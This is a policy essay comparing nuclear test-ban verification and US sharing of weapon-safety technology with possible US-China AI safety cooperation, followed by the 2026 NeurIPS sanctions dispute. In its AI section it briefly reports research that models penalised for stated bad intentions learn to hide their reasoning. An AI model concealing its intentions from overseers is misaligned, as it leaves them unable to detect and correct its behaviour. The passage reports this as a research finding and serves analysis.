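The administration had reasonable grounds for opposing the project. It wanted to keep testing for as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons, so better monitoring would not have changed its mind. A project meant to show that a test ban could be verified also helped Gorbachev's campaign for one. Moreover, there were no Soviet nuclear tests to record during the Soviet pause, and when testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet hosts had the Americans switch off the instruments during tests.

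Some moderate members of Congress nevertheless took the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing, and in August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn, days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland.

Амрамина and Пилипенко's *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project, goes further. It credits the project with helping to show that the Soviet Union had been wrongly accused of breaching the 150-kiloton limit, and so with getting the official talks moving. That is probably too generous, since the CIA had already lowered its estimates of Soviet yields early in 1986, before any American instrument reached Kazakhstan. The project more clearly succeeded in getting foreign instruments close to a Soviet test site, after Moscow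 had treated such requests as spying for decades.

Soviet policy was easier to change because few people in Moscow had to agree. *The paradox of state strength* (2009) finds that foreign and Soviet advocates of disarmament had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing in the 1980s. After 1989 they had more freedom to promote their ideas but less effect.

### Two explosions that both sides measured

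The US and Soviet governments took over in 1987. Neither had ratified the 1974 treaty, because they disagreed about how to verify its limit on the yield of nuclear tests. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* describes how specialists from both countries' nuclear weapons laboratories helped the diplomats in Geneva. The two sides agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would measure the yield of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They carried out the first test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

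The Americans used CORRTEX, which involved lowering a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and electrical pulses showed how quickly the cable was getting shorter, and so how fast the wave was moving. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, explains that the wave's initial speed increases with the yield. The method avoids the geological problem of measuring from thousands of kilometres away, but it requires foreigners to place equipment right beside a nuclear device.

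The White House said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiment had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness". Lamb rates CORRTEX as more intrusive than seismic methods, which is hard to dispute, since a seismometer can be in another country. The experiment gave the administration a demonstration of its preferred method, and it gave seismologists an independently measured explosion at the Soviet site, which they could use to check their formula. Both countries ratified the 1974 treaty in 1990, with new rules that allowed both kinds of measurement.

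### The treaty network and Russia

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. Its monitoring system follows the Geneva group's basic design, with national stations that use common formats and report to one centre. It adds sensors for underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The radioactivity sensors can show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves alone can't.

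The planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Stations send their data in near real time to Vienna, where a preparatory commission known as the CTBTO runs the data centre and sends member states the raw data and its analysis. By the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

All of this runs provisionally, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have never ratified it. Russia did, but in October 2023 its parliament voted to withdraw the ratification, by 415 to 0 in the lower house, and Vladimir Putin signed the law on 2 November. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia ‘Deratifies’ Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Russian officials said they would keep cooperating with the monitoring system.

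They seem to have done so. In December 2023, six weeks after the law, the CTBTO certified a seismic station at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk in the Russian Far East, which completed Russia's share of 32 facilities. The CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data* names the Russian defence ministry's Special Monitoring Service as its partner and the Canadian company Nanometrics as one of the contractors. Workers had finished the installation that August, eighteen months into the war, with a Canadian sensor in the borehole. The main delays came from a forestry permit dispute and the presence of rare lilies.

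In November 2024 CTBTO head Robert Floyd said that 32 Russian stations were providing data (Ghana News Agency, *Russia cooperating with nuclear watchdogs despite ban treaty exit*). Routine work also continued. The CTBTO invited bids for maintenance at the Russian stations in July 2024, and in May 2025 it trained their operators in Dubna together with the same defence ministry service (CTBTO, *Technical Training for Russian-Speaking Station Operators of the IMS Waveform Stations*). That year it was also renewing equipment at three Russian stations and urgently buying parts for a fourth, which was out of action or close to it. In November 2026 Russian experts joined a practice inspection in Namibia, Floyd told a Russian newspaper (Коммерсантъ, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026).

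These statements don't show how much of the time each station worked, and Floyd, who depends on Russian goodwill, has reason to be polite. But other governments receive the data directly and would notice if a large part of it stopped.

In August 2019, an explosion during a Russian military rocket test killed five nuclear workers. Euronews reported that the two monitoring sites nearest to the accident went offline within days and two more soon followed. At least one was transmitting again by 20 August. Moscow said that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business and that sharing radiation data was voluntary. The sites probably went offline because sensors meant to detect nuclear tests could also have revealed something about a secret weapon. A rupture can't explain the outage, because relations with the West were much better then than they are now.

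### Why the work lasted

The secrecy of the data therefore seems to matter more than the general state of relations. A seismic record normally shows the place, time and rough size of a tremor, which other countries can often work out from their own stations. Russia loses little by sharing its records, and in return it gets data from the United States, the only country with more stations in the network.

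The seismologists also had a narrow question that physics could answer. Someone who doubted a result could repeat the calculation from the same recordings, whatever they thought of the people who made them. The equipment has other uses, too. Twenty-two countries have agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings, which gives them a reason to support the network even if they never expect to detect a nuclear test.

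Shared measurements are less conclusive when the event is very small. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test near Lop Nur on 22 June 2020, with a magnitude of about 2.75. Floyd confirmed that the network had detected two tiny events there, twelve seconds apart, but said they were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT needed for it to identify a nuclear test (CTBTO, 2026). The Shagan River formula gives a yield of about five tonnes, or a few hundred if the explosion took place in a large cavity, but it is only a rough guide for such a small event at another site.

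The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the seismic data inconclusive. International inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but the country that made the accusation and the country it accused are both among the states keeping the treaty from taking effect. President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

### Where the comparison with AI fails

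Some of the Geneva group's approach could carry over to AI. Engineers from rival countries could agree on a common format for reporting failures, or for logging how much computation a training run uses, long before their governments want a treaty. Checking what a rival is actually training is much harder.

Seismometers abroad can detect an underground explosion without the tester's cooperation. A large AI training run uses a lot of electricity, and satellites can see the data centre, but nobody can tell from outside whether its chips are being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the machines, just as the Americans needed access to the Soviet bomb site to lay their cable, and this would bring them close to the code, data and model weights that the developer most wants to protect. Seismologists never had to solve this problem, because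 a seismogram doesn't reveal a bomb's design, but researchers are now working on ways to check a training run without exposing the developer's secrets.

AI also lacks a measure as stable as the kiloton, which is the same today as it was in 1974. The nearest equivalent is the amount of computation used in training, but developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more dangerous models.

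Checks on deployment, meaning how people use a finished model, have even less in common with test monitoring. For each nuclear explosion, a country has to build and detonate another bomb, which shakes the ground again. A model can be copied and run on ordinary rented computers in many places at once, and the copying produces no signal that a foreign station could detect.

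## Sharing nuclear weapon safety devices with rivals

Seismologists could compare recordings without discussing how anyone's bomb worked. But the devices that prevent accidental or unauthorized detonation are inside the bomb, so explaining them can reveal something about its design. The United States has explained some of these devices to rivals and refused to explain others.

### Locks and sensors

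A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Around 1960, American inspectors at bases in Germany and Turkey found allied pilots sitting in planes loaded with working American bombs. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons assigned to NATO forces.

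The early PALs were combination locks with three or four digits, or electrical switches that took a code of similar length. A thief trying one code every ten seconds could go through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. Trying every twelve-digit code, the length used in a later type, would take over 300,000 years. Later locks also disable the weapon after too many wrong entries.

Weapons designers realised that a thief could wire around early permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, so they buried later ones deep in the weapon and made tampering ruin it. An engineer has to know a weapon's circuits and explosives very well to build this kind of protection into it.

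An environmental sensing device keeps a weapon from arming outside its normal flight. A missile warhead accelerates hard, then falls freely, then slows down as it re-enters the atmosphere. The device checks for these conditions, which a warhead never meets if it falls off a truck or burns in a hangar.

In modern American nuclear weapons, two switches must close before power can reach the detonators. One responds to a coded input from the operator and the other to the weapon's flight. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing by mistake in an accident, and they fail independently, the chance that both close is one in a million. It is hard to be sure that they fail independently, since one fire could damage both, so engineers have to test for this in each design.

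### Four attempts at sharing

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the United States shares nuclear weapon safety technology with some countries and not others. Ding used archival documents and interviews to compare four cases that differed in how complex the technology was and how well the two countries' weapons engineers already knew each other.

| Recipient | Years | Technology | Earlier contact between weapons engineers | Outcome |
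|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Almost none | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Little | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Almost none | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Regular | Shared |

Ding argues that a country can share a simple safety device by describing the idea behind it. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, gave a public speech at a conference in Michigan in which he described the new coded locks on American nuclear weapons. A Soviet engineer who heard about the locks could design one without seeing an American bomb.

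Complex safety devices depend on tacit knowledge, so engineers have to work through problems together. To get useful advice, the recipient must describe its weapons and their vulnerabilities, and the engineers giving the advice may reveal the same things about their own. Neither side will talk this openly to strangers, so in Ding's account the engineers must already be in regular contact.

Recipients also fear sabotage. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. A country that accepts a finished device must either trust the supplier or have enough skill to inspect every part. Sharing only the idea behind the device carries much less of this risk, because the recipient builds the device itself.

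It is less clear that the American tip made Soviet weapons safer. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union introduced similar blocking devices only "much later" than its first deployments. At first, its leaders controlled most nuclear weapons by keeping them in separate storage under a special branch of the defence ministry. Missile crews took custody of warheads on a large scale only in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union deployed missiles in silos. When McNaughton spoke, the Soviet Union therefore needed such devices less than the United States did.

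### Proliferation, politics and readiness

Concern about proliferation could also explain the two refusals, since a safety device might help the recipient build better weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear weapon states and forbids them to help others acquire such weapons. Pakistan is not one of the five, so American officials had a legal reason for caution.

China is one of the five, so the treaty doesn't explain that refusal. American officials feared that China would learn too much about American warheads. Ding's theory includes the same fear, so the two explanations are hard to separate, but they differ over what would reduce it. Ding's answer is trust. Parity may also help, because two sides with equally good weapons have little to steal from each other. Olga Vorontsova, who worked at a Russian weapons institute, recalled that early contacts had reassured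 her colleagues that neither country had a critical advantage in its designs. China's warheads were well behind America's in the early 1990s, so parity may explain the difference between the Russian and Chinese cases as much as trust does.

Fear of political backlash is a weaker explanation. McNaughton described the locks publicly two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when helping Moscow was very unpopular. Washington withheld them from Pakistan even after September 2001, when Pakistan was a partner in the war in Afghanistan and the United States was paying for other measures to guard its nuclear sites. Fear of backlash better explains the case of China. The United States imposed sanctions after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

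However, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) dates cooperation between American and Chinese nuclear scientists to the years after the political opening of the early 1970s, when it covered nuclear science, nuclear power and civil safety. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, later helped to run a Stanford programme with Chinese experts. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes the programme's work between 2014 and 2020, which included protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. In July 2026, NTI held another unofficial meeting on nuclear security near Beijing, although rivalry has derailed the official talks (NTI, 2026). Contact on civil subjects can evidently continue for decades without leading to cooperation on warheads,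 so if contact is the deciding factor, it probably has to involve the people who build the weapons.

Another objection is that a government may take more risks with weapons it believes are safe. American policymakers feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. They had reason to worry, because the American military had accepted PALs partly because they let it spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control. Suppose a lock cuts the chance of unauthorised use by 90% for each weapon on alert, but the government responds by putting twenty times as many on alert. The total risk is then 0.1 × 20, or twice what it was before.

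### How engineers came to discuss warheads

American and Soviet weapons engineers first worked closely together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific head of one of Russia's two warhead design institutes, recalled that the Soviets feared the American measuring cable would also pick up electromagnetic signals from the bomb. They could hardly explain this without revealing what was secret about the signals. In the end the two sides filtered out the high frequencies, which the measurement didn't need.

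Avrorin's account appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), which collects the memories of more than twenty American and Russian participants. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Americans worried that poorly guarded weapons, nuclear material or unpaid weapons scientists would end up in other countries. The directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992. That year presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed on American aid to former Soviet weapons institutions. Russia Matters (2017) describes this as a considerable risk for both men. The aid became known as the Nunn-Lugar programme, after the senators who sponsored it.

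In December 1992, Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked to talk privately about taking warheads apart. They said the work was going to plan but some cooperation might help. While the governments considered a formal agreement, Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, used its own money to start joint seminars, with the State Department's approval. Six Americans and about thirty Russians met in Yekaterinburg in July 1993, and by the end of September the two sides had 40 projects under way, worth a total of $500,000. According to Center for Nonproliferation Studies material, both sides saw the seminars as a temporary measure until their governments agreed on something more formal.

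The governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange in December 1994, after three short rounds of negotiation. The engineers had been working together since well before the agreement, which is good evidence for Ding's argument. Rodion Voznyuk, one of the Russians, thought the seminars also showed his country's security officials that scientists could talk without breaking secrecy rules. But the people in the roundtable ran the programme and spoke about it up to two decades later, so they may well overrate their own part. American officials also urgently feared that Russian weapons would be stolen, and had no such fear about China's.

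### What the exchange covered

The agreement's terms raise a problem for Ding's comparison. *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994) allows only unclassified information. It covers safety during warhead dismantling, the protection of warheads "through external means", and advice on what each country should publish about warhead design. That includes containers, vehicles and alarms, but not locks built into a warhead. The United States may therefore have shared something less sensitive with Russia than what it refused to share with China and Pakistan, in which case the difference in outcome is weaker evidence about trust.

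Some of the work still needed close contact. Russian engineers and Sandia each built a system to monitor the condition of a warhead in its container. Each laboratory then tested the other's system and found that the two did much the same job. This also reduced the fear of hidden switches, since each side could learn from the other's equipment without having to rely on it.

Another success involved almost no tacit knowledge. At a workshop in the closed Russian city of Sarov in June 2000, specialists from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory explained that they used dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent, to dissolve explosives stuck to warhead parts. The Russians said the United States "has given us a gift".

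That advice could fit in a single sentence, but it came in the first formal exchange on safe dismantling, seven and a half years after the Russians had raised the subject at Los Alamos. A secret subject seems able to require as much trust as a complex one, even when the method is simple, though Ding links the need for trust to complexity. The Americans could explain PALs so early partly because they were willing to discuss them in public.

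Warhead safety was a small part of the laboratories' joint work. Alla Kassianova and Hecker, in an essay from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), count more than 400 joint papers, many on basic physics. Los Alamos and the weapons institute in Sarov ran over 25 joint series of experiments, which combined Russian explosive generators with American instruments and produced a record magnetic field. Both governments worried least about basic science, and the trust that grew there later helped with more sensitive subjects. A separate 1996 protocol kept the science unclassified and away from direct use in warheads, and required it to benefit both countries, according to a history from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023).

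### How the cooperation ended

The warhead exchange lapsed in 2005, long before Russia seized Crimea. Ding dates its end to 2007, and one Sandia participant remembers finishing the remaining work by 2009. Participants give different reasons for its decline.

- Mission drift: when the governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added ways to verify that a country was really dismantling its warheads. More money arrived and more laboratories joined, and several Americans think the programme lost its focus on safety.
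- Secrecy: verification brought the work closer to classified information. Voznyuk recalled that Russian officials rejected some projects and in 2003 told the institutes not to sign new contracts.
- Law: Washington proposed new terms on liability and intellectual property in 2006, and the discussions dragged on without producing a basis for new contracts.
- Resentment: the Americans paid for most of the work, and some of the Russians disliked the dependence. The Russians had also expected to receive fast American computers in the 1990s, but the State and Commerce departments blocked them.

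The agreement's renewal rule probably made it harder for the warhead exchange to survive these problems. The agreement lasted five years at a time. Unlike CERN's agreements with its Russian partners, it continued only if both governments agreed in writing, so officials could end the exchange by failing to agree.

The wider cooperation lasted longer but was also shrinking. In June 2013 a new agreement replaced the one behind the Nunn-Lugar programme and left out chemical and biological weapons. A Russian analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Sign New Anti-Proliferation Deal* (2013) said it was mostly about sharing expertise with other countries and did not cover dismantling weapons, except perhaps for some work on old nuclear submarines.

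The United States and Russia suspended nearly all their remaining joint work on nuclear security in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. Bunn and Kovchegin (2018) note in *Nuclear security in Russia* that Russia's protection of its nuclear material has continued to change since then, but that the rest of the world knows much less about those changes.

By 2014 some of these engineers had known each other for more than twenty years. Trust between engineers may be needed to start such cooperation, but it isn't enough to keep it going when governments want it to stop. Vorontsova still credits the warhead exchange with showing that "sensitive cooperation between the parties in the absence of political friendship" is possible. That is only partly convincing, because relations between Washington and Moscow were friendlier in the 1990s than at any time before or since.

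### An equivalent for AI

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the history of PALs to argue that making rivals' AI safer may be in the United States' own interest. It follows Ding in arguing that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. But it warns that technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable, and suggests that procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents are safer subjects to discuss. The United States might also learn from China, whose AI regulations already required incident reports.

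The closest AI equivalent of a permissive action link would be a system that encrypts a model's weights and lets them run only on approved machines with the right key. That could stop a thief from using the model, but it wouldn't stop the model from behaving dangerously while authorised staff are running it, which is the problem that most worries people who study loss of control. An environmental sensing device seems more relevant to that problem, because an AI agent could have a safeguard that stops it from working outside its intended setting. But software can imitate another computer's environment fairly easily, whereas a thief can't easily fake a missile's acceleration.

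Other AI safety methods are more like the early PALs, because someone could explain them in a paragraph and the recipient could build its own version. A laboratory might require two people to approve before anyone copies a model's weights, or make an agent ask a human before deleting files or moving money. Some warnings are equally easy to pass on. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for the bad intentions it writes down while reasoning can teach it to hide them. A Chinese laboratory can act on that warning without seeing OpenAI's code.

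The complex group probably includes testing for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from spies, and studying a model's internals to work out what it is doing. People get better at these by working on real systems. A tester has to know how to get a model to show an ability it normally doesn't, and a security engineer who asks a rival for advice has to describe where their own defences are weak. If Ding is right, laboratories will not share this knowledge until their engineers have worked together for some time.

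Unlike a lock on a nuclear weapon, which doesn't make the bomb more powerful, some AI safety methods can also make models more capable. Training a model on people's ratings, for example, is easy to explain but has this effect, and RAND points out that a government could also use it to train models in its own ideology. RAND adds that a test of hacking ability can help to train that ability, and that research into models' internal workings has inspired more efficient designs. Because even a method that is easy to share can be risky to share, each area of research needs to be judged separately.

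According to RAND, the worry about Pakistan's readiness also applies to AI, because a more reliable system is more likely to end up in a weapon or a power grid, where its remaining faults matter more. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same methods themselves, but thinks even a few months' lead could be valuable if progress speeds up.

Sharing procedures, as RAND prefers, reduces the risk of giving something away, but it may not build the contact that RAND thinks later cooperation will need. The American and Russian engineers came to trust each other through work on experiments and equipment. Officials comparing rules for incident reports would not get to know each other's technical work in the same way. The weapons laboratories started with basic physics, which was fairly harmless. A similar starting point is harder to find in AI, where basic research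 can lead to a better product within months.

American and Chinese engineers could each build a tool to detect dangerous behaviour in an older AI model whose weights anyone can already download, then test the other side's tool, much as Sandia and the Russians did with their warhead monitors. Neither side would have to reveal anything about its newest systems, but the results might not apply to those systems.

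## The NeurIPS sanctions dispute and the law on publishing

American and Russian weapons engineers needed years of contact before they could discuss warheads. Publishing a paper requires much less trust, because the authors choose what to reveal. American law also protects publication better than most other contact with a listed institution. Yet in March 2026 NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, wrongly announced that US sanctions law required it to refuse papers from many Chinese companies. The organisers withdrew the rule within the week, but Chinese scientific bodies had already started a boycott, which continued after the withdrawal.

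The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, began in 1987 and received more than 21,500 papers in 2025. Many AI safety papers appear there, and acceptance can establish a researcher's career. The NeurIPS Foundation, a Californian non-profit, runs NeurIPS, so American law applies wherever the conference is held. The 2026 meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Paris and Atlanta.

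### The week of 23 March

On Monday 23 March the foundation published its handbook for authors. The foundation said in it that American law barred it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people who represent sanctioned institutions, so it would not accept their papers. The handbook linked to a search tool run by OFAC, the Treasury office in charge of sanctions. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions.

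On Wednesday the China Computer Federation, a professional society, urged all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, as Guangming Daily's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* (2026) reports. Chinese universities use that list when they assess staff, so removal would have hurt the conference for years.

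On Thursday the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, joined the criticism and accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Researchers elsewhere also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, refused to review papers. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that at least six scholars publicly declined to serve as area chairs, the volunteers who oversee reviewers. One of them, Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, had been an area chair every year since 2020. The organisers at first replied that the rule concerned the foundation's legal duties and that they were taking legal advice.

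On Friday CAST announced that it would stop paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and stop counting the conference's papers in applications for its funding. NeurIPS apologised soon afterwards and narrowed the rule to the SDN list, Baptista reported for Reuters. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to restrict anyone "beyond our mandatory compliance obligations".

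It is unclear whether China forced the change. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an anonymous analysis, argues that China had leverage because the conference depends on Chinese papers and on China's share of its more than 20,000 volunteer reviewers. The analysis's estimate that mainland institutions account for only 12% to 15% of accepted papers is almost certainly too low. Tsinghua University alone contributed to 390 of about 5,300 papers in 2025, or more than 7%, and The Wire China cites a count in which China overtook the United States that year.

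The leverage was therefore real, but CAST's funding decision probably came too late to matter much, since the organisers were already consulting lawyers the day before. The computer federation's call for a boycott and the protests from outside China are more likely to have influenced them. The foundation would presumably have corrected a plain legal mistake eventually even without pressure, though perhaps not in four days.

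### Who could submit under each version

The first version of the rule covered far more than the SDN list. OFAC's search tool also includes several milder Treasury lists, one of which names Chinese military-industrial companies. That list bars Americans from trading the companies' shares, but it doesn't bar anyone from reviewing their papers. The Wire China (2025) had already warned that another American listing, of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, would make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI risks.

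| Institution | American listing | Eligible under the rule of 23 March? | Eligible under the rule of 27 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk, Hikvision, DJI | Entity List and the Treasury's military-industrial list | No | Yes |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Entity List | Unclear | Yes |
| Skoltech | SDN list | No | No |

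The second row is unclear because accounts of the tool differ. WIRED reports that the database included the Entity List, which would have shut out some of China's best engineering universities. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) identifies the tool as OFAC's, which omits the Entity List because a different department keeps that list. The Transmitter is probably right, but an author in Harbin had no easy way to tell, because the handbook referred to sanctioned institutions in general. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) likewise includes both universities among the bodies under sanctions from "various US government agencies".

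WIRED also names Tencent among the affected companies, but Tencent was on the Pentagon's list, which the Treasury's tool doesn't cover.

Others made the opposite mistake and exaggerated the SDN list. An automatic summary attached to Caixin's article wrongly includes Huawei, SenseTime and SMIC. Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on the list at about 873. If that is right, most of the Chinese names in the search tool are still barred, but they are mainly shippers, traders and parts suppliers that Washington accuses of dealing with Iran or Russia and that don't publish machine learning papers. The military-industrial list has only a few dozen names, but they include some of China's largest corporate AI laboratories.

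The narrowed rule still excludes some scientists. The SDN list, which WIRED describes as used mainly for terrorist groups and criminals, also includes Skoltech and Malek Ashtar University of Technology, which belongs to Iran's defence ministry. Under *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS refuses papers from anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". A doctoral student at Skoltech who works on AI safety is therefore excluded, and co-authors in Berlin may have to remove the student's name or not submit the paper to NeurIPS.

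The opinion article *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远* (Wang, 2026), by a senior researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, mentions an accusation that NeurIPS accepted and then rejected papers by Russian scholars in 2025. Wang gives no details, but such rejections would fit the rule NeurIPS says it applied in earlier years. No comparable boycott followed, and Russia supplies too few papers and reviewers for one to have worked.

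### What the Entity List leaves open

The Entity List restricts only what the export rules cover, and those rules exclude two large categories of information.

The first is published information. This includes a manuscript on its way to publication, so an author may send it to editors, reviewers and conference organisers abroad. The second is fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which the researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Americans and Huawei engineers may therefore review each other's papers. A joint project with Huawei is also possible if the partners intend to publish and nobody sends controlled chips, software or unpublished industrial know-how.

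American policy on this subject grew out of disputes in the early 1980s. In February 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Commerce Department told the American Vacuum Society that it would need export licences to let Soviet-bloc scientists attend its conference on bubble memory, a type of computer storage. The society withdrew their invitations. Chinese scientists could attend after promising not to pass on what they learned. That same month, the State Department kept Soviet scientists from attending a meeting on lasers.

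In August 1982, days before an optics symposium in San Diego, the Pentagon warned that some of the talks might break the export rules, and authors withdrew more than 100 unclassified papers. That autumn, a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that universities and open scientific exchange accounted for very little of the technology the Soviet Union was acquiring. The panel argued that staying ahead in research would make the United States safer than trying to keep research secret.

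President Ronald Reagan largely accepted that argument. National Security Decision Directive 189, of September 1985, set the policy that fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Under the directive, the government should classify any federally funded research it needs to keep secret. Administrations of both parties have kept the policy, but statutes can override it, and it doesn't cover work that a company keeps to itself. Much of what the leading AI companies know about their models' failures is unpublished, and an engineer who explains it privately to a listed Chinese laboratory can't rely on either exclusion.

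In May 2019, the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The engineering society IEEE soon told its journals that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers, though they could still submit them. IEEE was concerned that reviewers see manuscripts before they are public. The China Computer Federation broke off contact with part of IEEE in protest. Within days, the Commerce Department assured IEEE that the listing did not affect peer review, and IEEE lifted the restrictions on 2 June.

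### Sanctions and the exemption for information

The ban on dealing with anyone on the SDN list also covers services, even free ones such as a training course. But in 1988 Congress stopped presidents from using sanctions to block trade in books, films and other "informational materials", and in 1994 it extended the protection to newer media. OFAC reads this exemption as covering only works that already exist, and not as allowing an American to help create a work or substantially improve one.

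Nearly every scientific paper changes between submission and publication. In September 2003, however, OFAC told IEEE that it could publish Iranian manuscripts as they arrived but needed a licence to edit them. OFAC treated even grammar corrections as a service to Iran. IEEE had already been limiting what it did for authors in embargoed countries, and other publishers now had to consider doing the same.

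In April 2004, OFAC reversed itself and ruled that IEEE could review, copy-edit and publish papers from these countries without a licence. According to The Transmitter, this allowed IEEE to go on handling papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

The ruling did not cover more creative work, such as rewriting or co-writing a paper. Publishers sued that autumn, as did the Iranian lawyer and Nobel peace laureate Shirin Ebadi, who wanted an American agent's help with a memoir. In December 2004 OFAC issued a general permission for the ordinary business of publishing with people in Cuba, Iran and Sudan, including co-writing. OFAC excluded the three countries' governments from the permission but did not count universities as part of those governments.

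None of this fully settles whether NeurIPS may review a paper from Skoltech. The December permission covered particular countries, not everyone on the SDN list. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* calls the question a grey area and treats as the closest precedent a 2024 settlement in which OFAC accepted that an American foundation could let sanctioned people speak at its public events, as long as no money changed hands and they got no technical help. But the 2004 IEEE ruling is surely closer, since it dealt with peer review itself and the same exemption. NeurIPS's statement that the law strictly forbids peer review for SDNs therefore looks too strong.

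The foundation still has some reason to be careful. No court has ruled on the point, and OFAC's letter to IEEE was about authors in embargoed countries, not bodies whose assets the Treasury has frozen. A conference also sells tickets, gives travel grants and takes sponsors' money, and the exemption for information covers none of these. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least say whether they had asked OFAC for a waiver. A written answer from OFAC would help other conferences in the same position.

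The position for an American researcher or conference is roughly as follows.

| Activity | With an organisation on the Entity List | With an organisation on the SDN list |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and citing its papers | Legal | Legal |
| Reviewing and copy-editing its finished papers | Legal | Probably legal on the reasoning of 2004, but many organisers refuse |
| Writing a paper together | Legal if the partners intend to publish and use nothing controlled | Risky without permission |
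| Accepting its sponsorship | Usually legal | Illegal without permission |
| Sending it controlled chips or unpublished controlled technology | Needs an export licence | Illegal without permission |

### Joint work on open code

Linux shows why the row on writing together matters. Its kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers and phones. Anyone may read the kernel's code, and thousands of people contribute changes. Each part has one or more maintainers, who review changes and pass on the ones they approve.

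In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed about a dozen people with Russian ties from the list of maintainers. He publicly cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they supplied enough documentation. Linus Torvalds, the Finn who created Linux, refused to reverse the decision and made clear he had little sympathy for Russia. Several days later another senior developer, James Bottomley, passed on the lawyers' reasoning that people could not be maintainers if their employer was on the SDN list or belonged to a company on it. Huawei's engineers stayed because Huawei is only on the less restrictive lists.

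The kernel's code is as public as any journal article and counts as published information under the export rules. Programmers in Moscow can still download it. But a maintainer works with Americans on unfinished code month after month, and they improve each other's work. This is close to the kind of collaboration that OFAC's 2004 ruling for IEEE did not cover. The maintainer's work is also a service that helps a company keep its products working, which is harder to say of a reviewer's comments on a physics paper.

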